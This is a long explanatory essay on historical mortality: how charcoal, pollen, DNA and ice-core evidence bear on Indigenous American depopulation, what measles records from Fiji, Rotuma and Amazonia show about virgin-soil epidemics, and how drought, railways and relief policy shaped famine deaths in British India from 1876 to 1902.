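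The size of the smallpox toll is harder to explain. Smithsonian magazine and Scott both put smallpox deaths in the Americas at three to four million, though Scott adds that the toll may have been higher. That is about 6 or 7 percent of the loss that Koch and colleagues calculate. Yet if smallpox reached only 15 million people with no previous exposure and killed 30 percent of them, 4.5 million would have died in the first wave. Either the smallpox figure is too low, the hemisphere's population was smaller than 60 million, or other diseases, hunger and violence caused far more of the deaths than popular accounts suggest.

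### Charcoal and pollen from before Columbus

Archaeologists can estimate the rise and fall of a population without finding any bodies. Living things take in radioactive carbon-14, which decays at a known rate after they die, so archaeologists can date charcoal from a hearth. More people light more fires and leave more rubbish. If a region has many dated samples from one century and few from the next, its population probably fell.

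Robert Kelly and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to North America and concluded that the Indigenous population peaked at about 1150 and then declined, centuries before any European epidemic. The timing fits what archaeologists know of Cahokia, the largest town north of Mexico, which stood near modern St Louis and was almost empty by 1400.

The number of dated samples is only a rough measure of population because old charcoal has had longer to decay, archaeologists date some kinds of site more often than others, and mobile people leave fewer traces than farmers in permanent towns. A decline in dated samples can therefore mean that people dispersed rather than died. The method shows only relative changes in population.

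Pollen settles in layers on lake beds and provides a separate check. A shift from maize and weed pollen to tree pollen means that forest has grown back over cleared land. Mark Bush and colleagues (2021) compared 39 pollen records in *Widespread reforestation before European influence on Amazonia* and found no wave of regrowth after European arrival. At most sites, people had begun to abandon the land 300 to 600 years earlier, perhaps because of a changing climate, conflict or disease.

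Neither result shows that the later epidemics were small, because a population can shrink for three centuries and then lose most of its remaining people in a single century. But an earlier peak means that the ruins of large towns are a poor guide to the population in 1492, and that colonisers did not cause all the abandonment that archaeologists can see.

### A late collapse at Jemez

At Jemez, in the mountains of New Mexico, researchers could date the colonial decline itself. In *Native American depopulation, reforestation, and fire regimes in the Southwest United States*, Matthew Liebmann and colleagues (2016) studied 18 ruined villages of the Jemez people. They measured the remains of the buildings with laser scans from aircraft and used a new formula to estimate the number of inhabitants from those remains. Tree rings helped them establish when people had left each village.

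Spanish soldiers first came through the region in about 1540, but Liebmann and colleagues found no population collapse in the decades that followed. The population was still roughly 6,500 in the 1620s, when Franciscan missionaries settled among the villages. By 1680 it was below 900, a fall of 87 percent. Widespread forest fires also became more frequent after about 1640, once fewer people were gathering wood and clearing undergrowth.

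The result contradicts the idea that epidemics swept across the whole continent ahead of the Europeans and emptied regions no colonist had seen. In this region, disaster came with permanent colonial settlement rather than with a brief visit. But Jemez was a small province, and its dates cannot be generalized to Mexico or the Andes, where the Spaniards arrived earlier and in greater force.

### What surviving genes can measure

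Geneticists can also estimate a past population decline from the diversity that remains in DNA. They use the effective population size, the number of breeding people in an idealised population that would show the same diversity. It is usually several times smaller than the real population.

Brendan O'Fallon and Lars Fehren-Schmitz compared ancient and modern mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, in *Native Americans experienced a strong population bottleneck coincident with European contact* (2011). They estimated that the effective number of women fell by about half around 500 years ago. John Lindo and colleagues (2016) estimated a 57 percent fall among the Tsimshian of British Columbia about 175 years ago, around the time smallpox struck the coast.

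A fall of half in effective size is compatible with a fall of 90 percent in the number of people, because a short crash removes less genetic diversity than a long one, and a population that grows again quickly keeps much of its diversity. The studies confirm a severe and widespread decline around the time of European contact, but their error margins are too wide to show whether the high or low population estimates are right.

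### Farmland, forest and carbon dioxide

Koch and colleagues proposed that the loss of life in the Americas was large enough to change the atmosphere. Their argument runs in four steps:

1. Before 1492, each person used about 1.04 hectares of land, counting fields, fallow and cleared ground.
2. The loss of 54.5 million people left 55.8 million hectares untended, an area about the size of France. Their middle range is 39.0 to 78.4 million.
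3. As forest and other vegetation returned, the land absorbed 7.4 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 130 tonnes per hectare.
4. That much carbon equals 3.5 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. Responses elsewhere in the carbon cycle and changes in land use on other continents bring the total to about 5.

Air bubbles in Antarctic ice show that atmospheric carbon dioxide fell by 7 to 10 parts per million in the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries. On these figures, land use would explain roughly half to two-thirds of the fall. Koch and colleagues add that they cannot balance the sixteenth-century carbon budget without vegetation regrowth in the Americas.

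An ice core from Law Dome, in East Antarctica, shows a sharp dip in carbon dioxide at about 1610. In 2015, Simon Lewis and Mark Maslin proposed this dip as a marker for the start of the Anthropocene, the suggested geological age of human influence. Amy King and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling ice core CO2 and land-use change following New World-Old World contact*, measured carbon dioxide over the same centuries in the Skytrain core from West Antarctica. They found no sudden dip and concluded that a few unusually low measurements had probably produced the one at Law Dome. In their reconstruction, carbon dioxide fell by about 0.5 parts per million per decade from 1516 to 1670.

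The slow decline makes the case for human influence more plausible in one respect. King and colleagues found that no land-use scenario, however extreme, could produce the sudden drop, while large changes in land use after contact could fit a gradual one. If the population fell at different times in different regions, the resulting decline should be gradual.

But the slope does not measure the number of dead. King and colleagues estimate that the world's land absorbed about 2.6 billion tonnes of carbon per decade, or 40 billion tonnes over the 154 years, more than five times the 7.4 billion that Koch and colleagues attribute to regrowth in the Americas. The comparison is rough because the larger figure allows for the carbon that oceans release when the air holds less of it. Even so, much of the uptake probably had other causes, such as a cooler climate that slowed the decay of dead plants.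 The regrowth calculation also starts from an estimate of the population, and half as many people using twice as much land each would leave the same trace in the ice.

If Bush and colleagues are right about Amazonia, some of the forest that Koch and colleagues think grew after 1492 was already standing by then. Most estimates put most of the hemisphere's farmers in Mexico and the Andes, so this would weaken the carbon argument but not refute it.

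### Where the ground and the documents disagree

The chronicler Gaspar de Carvajal travelled down the Amazon with a Spanish expedition in 1542 and described large towns crowded along its banks. Bush and colleagues found land that people had largely abandoned long before. Both can be right, because a lake collects pollen mainly from its surroundings, and samples from 39 lakes could miss a dense population on the banks of the main river. Archaeologists would have to date more riverside settlements to find out whether both are right.

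Chroniclers reported that an epidemic struck the Andes before the Spaniards arrived. The Inca emperor Huayna Capac died in about 1527, possibly of smallpox, and the war between his sons helped Francisco Pizarro conquer the empire. No one has found smallpox in a body from those years, and the Chilean mummies could date from as late as 1631, so they don't show whether the virus came before Pizarro. The records for Chile are also uncertain. Scott gives 1561 for the first widely accepted outbreak in the north, while Constanza de la Fuente Castro, one of the researchers at Camarones 9, told Scientific American that there was no historical record of smallpox "here," which may refer only to the area around the cemetery.

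The evidence conflicts most sharply for Hispaniola. *A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean* (Fernandes et al., 2021) estimates that Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together had 10,000 to 50,000 people shortly before contact. It bases this on the long stretches of identical DNA that people share when their ancestors came from a small community. The Spanish counted 60,000 people on Hispaniola alone in 1508. The genetic estimate depends on an uncertain conversion from effective to actual population, and a threefold error in that conversion could bring it above the Spanish count. But no plausible correction would raise it to the three or four million that Las Casas claimed.

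## Epidemics recorded as they happened: why newly reached peoples died in such numbers

By the late nineteenth century, doctors, officials or missionaries living among some newly reached peoples were recording who died, when, and of what. Nobody had kept such records on Hispaniola in the 1490s or in the Mexican highlands in 1545. The later records cover small populations, mostly in the Pacific and Amazonia, and can't supply a death toll for the Americas, but they help explain why a common disease could kill so many people when it first arrived.

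### Fiji, 1875

The king of Fiji's party brought measles home from Sydney in January 1875 on a British warship, HMS Dido. The new colony had no quarantine system, so nobody isolated the passengers. *Epidemics in Fiji's history* (Halter, Nicole and Subramani, 2023) traces the spread through government papers and the local newspaper. Ten days after the ship arrived, the colonial administrator met close to seventy chiefs from the interior to explain British rule. Some of his delegation had measles. The chiefs feasted and traded with the visitors, then went home to the mountains. By the time the government issued its first warning, on 12 February, nearly a hundred of the 147 native constables were infected.

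The official estimate was 40,000 deaths, a quarter of all Fijians. The demographer Norma McArthur's later calculations suggest a figure between 30,000 and 40,000.

Death rates varied widely among Fijians, though none of them had met measles before. Shanks reports in *Pacific Island Societies Destabilised by Infectious Diseases* that all or nearly all of the 69 chiefs at the meeting died, though the records are uncertain. Of 140 Fijian police who had accompanied the king, 6 percent died, compared with about 20 percent of the general population. Shanks suspects, based on outbreaks elsewhere, that the chiefs died because custom required their followers to crowd around the sickbed, which exposed them to more of the virus and to other germs. The police were also presumably fit men to begin with. But an inborn weakness shared by all Fijians can't explain such large differences among them.

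Private letters from Fiji, which The Waka Maori reprinted in June 1875, described people dying of measles "followed by dysentery and congestion of the lungs." Dysentery appeared again on Rotuma 36 years later, where a doctor recorded it death by death.

### Rotuma, 1911

Rotuma is a Polynesian island 14 kilometres long that Britain governed as part of Fiji. Its people lived on root crops, coconuts, pigs and fish. Officials feared that the population was dying out, so they counted it at least once a year and registered every death. The doctor who ran the island, Hugh Macdonald, was on leave when the two infected passengers, both women, came ashore.

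Shanks, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Extreme Mortality After First Introduction of Measles Virus to the Polynesian Island*, used Macdonald's registers to follow all 2,616 Rotumans who were alive at some point that year, including about 200 living in Fiji. The first measles deaths came in February. Within about five weeks measles was killing people in all seven districts, and deaths peaked in April.

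| Age | People | Measles deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 | 476 | 84 | 18% |
| 6 to 15 | 573 | 56 | 10% |
| 16 to 35 | 903 | 136 | 15% |
| 36 to 55 | 488 | 49 | 10% |
| Over 55 | 176 | 9 | 5% |

Young adults, usually the healthiest people in a community, died more often than older children. More than half of the babies born in 1910 and 1911 died within two years of the epidemic. Few of the old people died, which is odd if no one had ever had measles before. But chiefs remembered a deadly epidemic from their childhood, which one of them took to be measles, so some of the oldest islanders may have been immune. Shanks and colleagues think they were not, because people as old as 80 died.

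Measles usually kills through pneumonia, but on Rotuma three-quarters of the measles deaths involved diarrhoea, dysentery or inflammation of the gut, and only one death involved a lung infection such as pneumonia or influenza. Tuberculosis also killed more islanders in 1911 than in any other year up to 1960, probably because measles weakens the defences that keep old infections dormant.

Whole villages probably fell ill at once, and Shanks and colleagues think that thirst and hunger added to the deaths. The register can't confirm this, since a doctor would write "measles with diarrhoea" whether or not more water would have saved the child. Macdonald blamed parents for giving sick children fruit, and others blamed feverish patients for standing in streams to cool down.

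Published death counts for the epidemic differ, though they all seem to come from Macdonald's records. *A Recent Epidemic of Measles at Rotuma* (1913), a notice of a talk given in London, gives a population of 1,973, with 489 deaths during the epidemic and 326 deaths from measles. *Population and Health*, a chapter in Alan Howard and Jan Rensel's history of Rotuma, gives 401 deaths between 26 February and 28 June, 335 of them from measles. Shanks and colleagues count 491 deaths in the whole year and 334 from measles.

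The three measles totals are within nine of each other, and the gap probably comes from deaths with more than one listed cause. The 1913 total of 489 almost certainly covers all of 1911, not just the epidemic months, because it is so close to the full-year figure. The 1,973 inhabitants must be the survivors, since a cable in the Stratford Evening Post's *Epidemic of Measles* (1911) reported a fall from 2,400 people to barely 1,900, and Howard and Rensel give a population of 1,937 after the epidemic. About a fifth of the island died from all causes, not the quarter that dividing 489 by 1,973 would suggest. Measles killed 12.8 percent of all Rotumans, or 13.8 percent of the 2,399 who were on the island.

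Excess deaths exceeded the deaths registered as measles by about 40. Between 1905 and 1909 about 46 people in every thousand died each year, which would mean about 110 deaths in a population of 2,400. The island had 487, an excess of about 375. Some of those 40 may have died of tuberculosis or dysentery that measles had made worse, and influenza and mumps also spread on the island later in the year.

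### Measles alone, or measles and a second infection

Cant and colleagues estimate the case fatality rate at 14 percent or 3 percent, depending on what they assume about the gut infections. In all their models, people who catch measles incubate it for eight days, are infectious for seven, and then either die or become immune. In the simplest model, measles itself causes every death, which gives the 14 percent estimate.

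The other two models add a period after measles when the immune system is still weak and a gut microbe can kill. In one, the microbe was new to the island and arrived with the measles. In the other, the islanders already carried it, probably harmlessly. Both give the lower estimate for measles itself. If the microbe was new, the weak period lasts 22 days on average, and a gut infection during it kills 60 percent of those infected. If the islanders already carried it, the figures are 10 days and 14 percent.

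All the models fit the total deaths, but Cant and colleagues prefer those with a second infection because they give measles a fatality rate of 2.8 percent, close to the 2.4 percent typical of low-income countries in recent decades. A rate of 14 percent would make Rotuma an outlier.

This is a reasonable argument, but it partly replaces one puzzle with another, because a dysentery that kills 60 percent of patients also needs explaining. Penman and colleagues do cite a similar case, an 1890 report of dysentery on a ship carrying labourers from the Solomon Islands to Fiji, which killed half of those infected within ten days. The models also leave out thirst, hunger and nursing, so they attribute to infection any death that a few days of care would have prevented. They do show that measles need not have been unusually deadly to Rotumans.

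Measles killed 140 children under 16 on Rotuma in 1911, or 13 percent of that age group. When it returned in 1927–28, it killed only nine, or about 1 percent if children made up roughly the same share of the population as in 1911. These children had not been exposed to measles before either, and there was still no vaccine or antibiotic, but most adults were now immune and could look after them. Nobody recorded how many children caught the disease, so part of the fall may reflect a smaller outbreak, but sixteen years is too short for the islanders' genes to have changed much.

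### How small populations lose their immunity

Measles gives survivors lifelong immunity, so the virus can persist only where enough children are born to keep it circulating. Rotuma had about 110 births a year, or three or four in the twelve days between one round of measles cases and the next. After an epidemic had infected nearly everyone, too few people were left to infect, and the virus disappeared. It could come back only on another ship.

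In 1957 the statistician Maurice Bartlett compared measles in 19 towns in England and Wales and found that it was always present only in cities of more than about 250,000 people. Most Amazonian societies have a few hundred members, too few to keep measles circulating. After an outbreak ends, immune people grow old and die, and the children born since have never had the disease. If it doesn't return for sixty or seventy years, almost the whole population is susceptible again. A people can therefore suffer a virgin-soil epidemic several centuries after Europeans first brought the disease to their part of the world.

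Isolation seems to reduce people's protection against more than one disease at a time. *Pacific islands which escaped the 1918–1919 influenza pandemic* (Shanks and Brundage, 2012) compares what happened when influenza later reached a few islands that the pandemic had missed. In American Samoa and New Caledonia, which were established colonial outposts, it infected many people but killed very few. Many people died on the far more isolated islands of Niue and Rotuma, and on two others. One explanation is that regular shipping had exposed people in the outposts to a wider range of respiratory infections, which gave them some general protection. Rotuma had closed itself to ships from November 1918 to February 1919, which saved it from the pandemic but also prolonged its isolation.

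### First contacts in Amazonia

Death rates varied widely across the 117 Amazonian epidemics that Walker and colleagues studied. The median was 18 percent, but some outbreaks killed fewer than 1 percent of a society and one killed 97 percent. Measles, influenza and malaria made up three-quarters of the recorded diseases and had similar death rates. Nearly all the epidemics stayed within a single society. The only clear exceptions were three in the Upper Xingu region of Brazil, where influenza in 1948 and measles in 1954 and 1965 reached ten societies. Officials had moved some of these societies closer together.

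Walker and colleagues fitted a curve in which the average death rate starts at 26 percent in the year of first peaceful contact and halves about every 19 years. Death rates also fell with the calendar year, regardless of how long contact had lasted. They estimate that a first contact in 2015 would have killed 10 percent of people in a year, compared with 24 percent in 1963. Each trend explains only about a fifth of the variation between epidemics.

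The sample misses some of the deadliest and some of the mildest outbreaks. A group that an epidemic wiped out before any outsider arrived left no record, and people had little reason to record an outbreak that killed no one. The improvement also has several possible causes, because over time survivors of earlier outbreaks become immune, clinics and vaccines arrive, and more visitors are vaccinated.

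Kim Hill, an anthropologist and one of the three researchers, was present within weeks of several first contacts, and his experience separates some of these causes. In 1978 missionaries and anthropologists met a band of 25 Aché, a forest people of Paraguay. The visitors gave antibiotic injections when colds turned into pneumonia, and fed anyone too ill to find food. One person died. Another 35 Aché made contact in 1979 with a missionary family that stayed with them, and none died. At the median death rate for Amazonian epidemics, about 11 of these 60 people would have died.

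Deaths resumed when the help stopped. Missionaries cared for the Yora of Peru for up to six months after contact in 1986 and then went on leave, and dozens of Yora died within a few weeks. Much the same had happened at an Aché settlement in 1975. These are one researcher's accounts of a few small groups, not controlled trials, but they suggest that care could keep newly contacted people alive even when they had no previous exposure.

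Contact that people remembered as kind could still be deadly. Around 1962 a Colombian rancher persuaded many of the Hitnü, forest hunters who lived in scattered groups, to settle beside his ranch. He built them houses and a ball court, and the present Hitnü chief still calls him a good man. In *Epidemia (romé) de sarampión entre los Hitnü (Arauca, Colombia, 1964)*, Amaya-Castellanos, Lobo-Guerrero and colleagues (2025) use survivors' accounts to reconstruct what followed. About 300 people moved in, and two years later measles killed at least 100 of them. The survivors burned the village and went back to the forest.

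### The Yanomami

The Yanomami live in the forest on both sides of the border between Brazil and Venezuela. Measles reached them through a mission in Brazil in late 1967 and spread into Venezuela early in 1968. The geneticist James Neel and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon arrived around the same time to collect blood samples, and they brought measles vaccine with them. Their team vaccinated villages ahead of the epidemic and treated pneumonia with antibiotics. Neel attributed many of the deaths to the collapse of village life when nearly everyone was sick at once.

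In 2000 the journalist Patrick Tierney accused Neel of making the epidemic worse with the vaccine, or even starting it. Later reviews rejected the charge. Measles was already spreading when the team arrived, and nobody has documented the vaccine virus passing from one person to another.

About 40,000 gold miners entered Yanomami land in Brazil in the late 1980s. The malaria and other infections they brought, along with violence, killed more than a tenth of the Yanomami there within a few years. Brazil expelled most of the miners in the early 1990s, but large numbers returned in the late 2010s. In January 2023 the government declared a public health emergency after reports that 570 Yanomami children under five had died of preventable causes in four years, many from malnutrition, pneumonia or malaria. Officials recorded more deaths in 2023 than in 2022, partly because clinics had reopened and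 staff were recording deaths again.

By then most Yanomami communities had been in contact with outsiders for decades, so lack of previous exposure can't explain most of these deaths. Malaria mosquitoes bred in the mining pits, the miners frightened off game and polluted rivers, and sick adults could not tend their gardens.

### Exposure, genes or living conditions

Alfred Crosby set out the virgin-soil thesis in a 1976 essay. Many later writers reduced it to the claim that Indigenous Americans "had no immunity" and left out the breakdown in food supplies and nursing, which Crosby also stressed. He doubted that Indigenous Americans were born weaker.

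The historian and physician David Jones replied to the simplified version in *Virgin Soils Revisited* (2003). He argued that the phrase "no immunity" confuses lacking antibodies, which anyone can acquire, with lacking the right genes, and that it makes the deaths look inevitable. Hunger, exhaustion, war and the loss of land make most infections more deadly, and colonists caused much of each.

Walker and colleagues review two genetic hypotheses. The first is that the small groups that founded Amazonian societies carried little variety in their immune genes, so a virus that got past one person's defences could easily get past the next person's. The second is that peoples who had never lived with these diseases had not undergone natural selection for resistance to them. Measles deaths on Rotuma offer some support for a genetic effect. People with two Rotuman parents died at about three times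 the rate of people with mixed Pacific Island parents, but the second group had only 89 members and four deaths, so a handful more deaths would have changed the result.

Other outbreaks are evidence against a genetic explanation. In 1915 measles spread among Scottish soldiers. It killed 12 percent of recruits from the rural Highlands, nearly the same share as on Rotuma, while men from Glasgow, who had probably had it as children, were spared. In 1951 measles reached an isolated Inuit population in southern Greenland and killed 1.8 percent, about the same share as in the Faroe Islands in 1846, though the two peoples have very different ancestry. Measles also killed very large numbers of people in the British concentration camps of the Boer War, where many inmates were of European descent.

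Penman and colleagues tested the second genetic hypothesis in their model of Pacific epidemics. Natural selection could produce the observed pattern of a single crash, but in most versions of the model it did so only if protective genes were already common on many unrelated islands before the diseases arrived. Penman and colleagues consider that unlikely.

Jones's argument fits the Hitnü and the Yanomami well. Studies in rural Bangladesh also support it. Measles there killed up to 1.8 percent of infected children in ordinary years, but 3.8 percent in a group mostly born during a famine. The argument fits Rotuma less well. The islanders had kept their land and gardens, and they had a hospital and a doctor, who was away only when the infection arrived. The epidemic still killed about one in seven people on the island. When almost everyone catches a disease in the same few weeks, care can break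 down without any earlier hunger or displacement.

This evidence suggests that lack of earlier exposure explains why so many people fell ill together, and that food, water and nursing decided how many of them lived. Genes may have made a small difference. A loss of 90 percent still takes a series of epidemics, and because survivors normally have children between epidemics, it also takes something that stops the population from recovering, such as hunger, eviction or forced labour.

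## Rainfall, railway and death records: famine in British India, 1876–1902

When measles reached Rotuma, the islanders had food in their gardens but almost no one had caught the disease before. In India, people had lived with malaria, cholera and dysentery for generations, but these diseases killed millions of them in 1876–78, 1896–97 and 1899–1900, when the rains failed and the poor could not get food.

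Officials in British India measured rainfall, collected market prices and registered deaths, and engineers recorded when each railway line opened. Historians can use these records to test explanations of the famines, though they are weakest for the worst months.

### How a dry year killed

The summer monsoon brings more than 80 percent of India's yearly rain (Mishra and Aadhar, 2021, *Famines and likelihood of consecutive megadroughts in India*). In 1885 farmers irrigated only 12 percent of the cultivated land. When the monsoon failed, there was little farm work, so labourers lost their wages just as grain prices rose. The economist Amartya Sen calls this an entitlement failure, in which people starve because they cannot grow, buy or claim food, even where food exists.

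All three famines centred on the Deccan, the dry plateau of the southern and central peninsula. The worst-hit districts were inland from Madras (now Chennai) in 1876–78 and further west, towards Bombay (now Mumbai), in the 1890s. Hunger also spread well beyond the plateau. More than 1.2 million people died in 1877 in northern provinces and nearby parts of the Punjab, according to *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel's reply to the economic historian Tirthankar Roy.

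The registers list few of the deaths as starvation. Hungry people left home to look for work or food, gathered at relief sites and drank whatever water was left, and cholera and dysentery spread among them. The largest wave of deaths usually came after the rains returned and ended the drought, because mosquitoes bred again and malaria infected people who had been underfed for a year or more.

### Two ways to count the dead

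Provinces began publishing death figures in annual sanitary reports in the 1860s, and regular censuses followed in the 1870s (Tumbe 2020, *Pandemics and Historical Mortality in India*). Demographers use both to estimate excess deaths.

Researchers estimate excess deaths from the registers by subtracting the death rate of ordinary years from the famine rate and multiplying by the population. Suppose a province of 20 million people registers 25 deaths per thousand in an ordinary year and 55 in a famine year. The excess is 600,000. If officials missed a third of all deaths in both years, the true excess is 900,000. Village headmen and watchmen kept the registers, and they probably missed more deaths during a famine, when whole families were on the move. They also had no medical training, and filed 41 percent of all deaths between 1870 and 1930 under "fevers," mostly malaria.

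Demographers compare the population counted in the census after a famine with the number they would expect from normal growth. If a province of 20 million usually grows by 0.5 percent a year, it should have about 21 million people after ten years. If the census finds 19 million, 2 million are missing. Some of them moved away, and others were never born, because starving women conceive fewer children. An undercount in the first census would also make the loss look smaller than it was.

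Roy estimates that the three famines together killed 13 to 16 million people, according to Sweeney's study of Indian railway finance. The World Peace Foundation gives 6.1 million deaths for 1876–78 and 5.5 million for 1896–97, and Mishra and Aadhar give 1 to 4.5 million for 1899–1900, which adds up to a similar total of 12.6 to 16.1 million. This agreement is limited evidence that the totals are right, because most estimates rest on the same registers and censuses.

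The historian Mike Davis gives a much wider range of 12.2 to 29.3 million deaths. Mongabay-India's *Most famines in south India under British rule due to minor rainfall* (2021) applies this range to the famine of 1876–78 alone, but Davis's range also covers 1896 to 1902. Its upper end depends on a contemporary estimate of 19 million deaths for those later years, more than double most modern estimates.

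### How much of it was drought

Vimal Mishra and colleagues, in *Drought and Famine in India, 1870-2016* (2019), tested whether famines followed drought. They used weather station records and a computer model to reconstruct each year's soil moisture, which affects crops more directly than rainfall does. They then compared the dry periods with six major famines, which they date to 1873–74, 1876, 1877, 1896–97, 1899 and 1943. All but the Bengal famine of 1943 followed a soil moisture drought. The three deadliest droughts, in 1877, 1896 and 1899, coincided with El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that often weakens the monsoon.

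Six cases is a small sample, and 1876 and 1877 belong to one famine, so the count is closer to four out of five. Mishra and colleagues also found five major droughts that no famine followed, two under British rule and three after independence in 1947. Drought was therefore nearly necessary for the nineteenth-century famines, but it was not enough to cause one.

Researchers disagree about how bad the droughts were. According to Mongabay-India, Atreyee Bhattacharya and colleagues combined rain gauge data with tree rings and cave deposits, and searched more than 600 British administrative documents for mentions of "rain failure." They found that most famines in the dry south came when rainfall was only 13 to 17 percent below average, which is within the normal range. Roy's *Colonialism did not cause the Indian famines* describes 1877 as the driest year between 1871 and 1978, with rainfall 30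 percent short, and gives a 25 percent shortfall for 1896 and 1899.

Both sets of figures can be right, because Bhattacharya and colleagues describe the typical deficit across many famines, while Roy picks out the driest years of the worst ones. His figures are the better guide to 1877, 1896 and 1899. But a deficit of that size does not have to kill millions. In 2002 the monsoon was 19 to 21 percent short, and India lost about 1 percent of its national income but had no famine. By then India was far richer and had public food stocks, so the comparison shows how much protection is possible, but not how much the government of 1877 could have provided.

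Tree rings are less useful for 1877. Mishra and Aadhar used a drought index based on them and found drought over only 28 percent of India that year, compared with 55 percent in 1804 and 40 percent in 1900. The index covers June to August, so it misses September and the autumn rains on which much of the south depends.

### What the railways changed

India's railways grew from a few lines in the 1850s to a network that reached nearly every district by 1919. Peacetime famine ended over roughly the same years. Mohandas Gandhi and other nationalists said the railways made famine worse because they let merchants send grain away to wherever it fetched the highest price. Officials expected trains to relieve famine by bringing grain in.

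Burgess and Donaldson (2010), in *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks*, tested this on 125 districts under direct British rule from 1875 to 1919. They scored each district each year from 0 (no scarcity) to 3 (severe famine), using a historian's catalogue of official reports. They compared how strongly the score depended on local rainfall before and after a railway reached the district. Their model controls for fixed differences between districts and for anything that affected all districts in the same year.

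In a district without a railway, 30 centimetres less rain roughly doubled the odds of a worse famine score (a rainfall coefficient of −2.22 per metre). In a district with one, the same drop raised the odds by about 11 percent (a coefficient of −0.36, barely distinguishable from zero). Burgess and Donaldson call the work preliminary.

In *Can Openness to Trade Reduce Income Volatility*, Burgess and Donaldson (2012) replaced the famine scores with registered deaths. The paper covers 239 districts, with death records from 1870 to 1930. Before a district had a railway, a metre less rain raised its death rate by about 12 percent, and afterwards by about 2 percent. Deaths from plague, smallpox and accidents, which Burgess and Donaldson did not expect to rise in a famine, showed no such pattern. Food prices could explain the railway's effect. A metre less rain on a crop raised its price by about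 half in a district without a railway, but hardly changed it in a connected district.

This is good evidence that a connected district was safer than an unconnected one in the same year. It is weaker evidence on the nationalists' complaint that exports raised grain prices across the whole country, because the model removes anything common to all districts in a given year and so cannot detect such a rise. Some of the gap between districts may also come from harm to those without a railway. Donaldson (2009), in *Railroads, economic development and famine prevention*, found that a new line raised incomes where it ran but lowered them in neighbouring areas that it did not reach.

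Another limit is that Burgess and Donaldson measure income by the value of crops per acre, adjusted for food prices. This tracks the income of someone who owns land, but it is a poor guide to that of a landless labourer who had no work in a drought and no money for the grain arriving by train. The effect on deaths that they estimate is also small compared with that of a famine, which could double a district's death rate. A regression over sixty years mostly reflects ordinary dry years. The 2010 study also leaves out the princely states, which Indian rulers governed and where many people died.

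Military needs decided many of the railway routes, which helps the comparison, but after 1880 the government also built lines to relieve famine. Over the same decades it improved famine relief and the control of epidemics. Burgess and Donaldson's result held when they allowed for a steady change over time in the effect of rain, but this cannot rule out the effect of a reform that reached the same districts at about the same time as the railways.

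### Temple's ration and the Famine Codes

Sir Richard Temple, the official most closely associated with harsh famine relief, had earlier run the most generous relief operation of the period. When drought struck Bihar in 1873–74, he imported large amounts of rice from Burma and distributed food freely. Few people died in the British districts, and his superiors criticised him for spending too much.

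In 1876 the rains failed in southern India, and the new viceroy, Lord Lytton, refused to control grain prices or stop exports. Many officials had learned from Adam Smith that free trade would bring grain to hungry districts, because high prices would give merchants a reason to send it there. But merchants send grain to people who can pay, and labourers without work could not.

Lytton sent Temple to the famine districts in early 1877 with instructions to save money. On relief works, where the hungry dug canals or broke stones, Temple cut a man's daily wage to one pound of grain plus a small coin. A pound of rice gives about 1,600 calories, about half what a man needs for heavy labour. William Cornish, the chief health officer of Madras, argued for at least a pound and a half, with vegetables and protein. The Madras government raised the ration within months, though not to the level he wanted.

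Sullivan and Hickel repeat Davis's description of the relief centres as "extermination camps," with death rates approaching 94 percent. That figure is an annual rate calculated from a single month, in which about 8 in every 100 inmates died. This is still an appalling rate, but many people were close to death when they arrived, and the records don't show how much the ration contributed to the deaths and how much people's condition on arrival did.

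In 1880 a government Famine Commission traced the famines to unusual drought, but it rejected the view, common among officials, that famine was a natural check on overpopulation and that relief was pointless. It recommended more railways and irrigation and a standing system of relief. Provinces then wrote Famine Codes instructing officials to watch for signs such as rising prices and wandering families, open public works early, pay workers enough to eat and give free food to those who could not work. The Commission kept Lytton's rule against interfering in the grain trade, but it praised a Mughal emperor who had bought grain, sold it cheaply and cancelled rents.

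The codes did not prevent the famines of 1896–97 and 1899–1900, in which millions died. One reason, according to Roy (2016) in *Were Indian Famines 'Natural' Or 'Manmade'*, is that officials in 1896–97 could visit only a few dozen villages each, and fewer in the rainy season. They often learned of a famine months late, when starving people walked out of the affected districts. In 1907–08 the system worked better, and the government contained the effects of a widespread crop failure.

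### Davis and Roy

In *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001), Davis argues that El Niño droughts led to mass death because British rule had tied Indian farmers to world markets. Farmers owed taxes in cash and sold more of their grain, so villages held smaller reserves. When the rains failed, free-trade officials let grain leave the country and kept relief to a minimum. Sullivan and Hickel add the "drain" as a cause, meaning the yearly outflow of goods to Britain for which India received nothing. They cite the economist Romesh Dutt, who calculated in 1902 that the drain could have fed 25 million people.

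Roy answers that geography started the famines. The Deccan had no rivers fed by Himalayan snow, so when the monsoon failed, people lost their drinking water as well as their crops. In *Famines in India* (2021), Roy goes further and calls these famines failures of water supply first and food supply second. Wells, canals and other water works built between about 1880 and 1930 helped end them. In this view, the state was too weak to do much more because it collected only about 3 percent of national income in tax.

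Roy also argues that a good theory should explain why famines ended as well as why they began. He concludes that colonial rule cannot be the cause, because it lasted until 1947 but famine had almost disappeared by about 1915. The test is too strict, since a famine can need several conditions at once, such as drought, poverty and weak relief, and will stop when any one of them changes. Roy's own explanation for the end of famine includes better relief, which was a change of policy.

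The argument about state capacity has a similar weakness. The government was poor, but Roy acknowledges that it spent heavily on its army, and Sweeney notes that the Second Afghan War added to its costs in the late 1870s. Temple's operation in Bihar shows that the government could import food on a large scale when it chose to, though that drought was shorter and Burmese rice was easy to ship to Bengal. Roy's argument that the government lacked information is harder to dismiss. It explains a late response in remote districts, but not a decision to cut the ration of people already working for relief.

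Roy's account of water fits the cholera deaths well. It fits the malaria deaths less well, because they peaked after the rains returned, among people weakened by months of hunger.

The dispute over exports is mostly about different measurements. Roy cites the economist Martin Ravallion, who found in 1987 that food exports fell after bad harvests and rose after good ones, which steadied India's food supply. Sullivan and Hickel reply that India still exported record amounts of grain during the famines. Both can be true, because exports can fall after a bad harvest and still be large. Neither finding shows whether grain that stayed in India would have reached labourers in the Deccan, who would have needed wages to buy it or free food.

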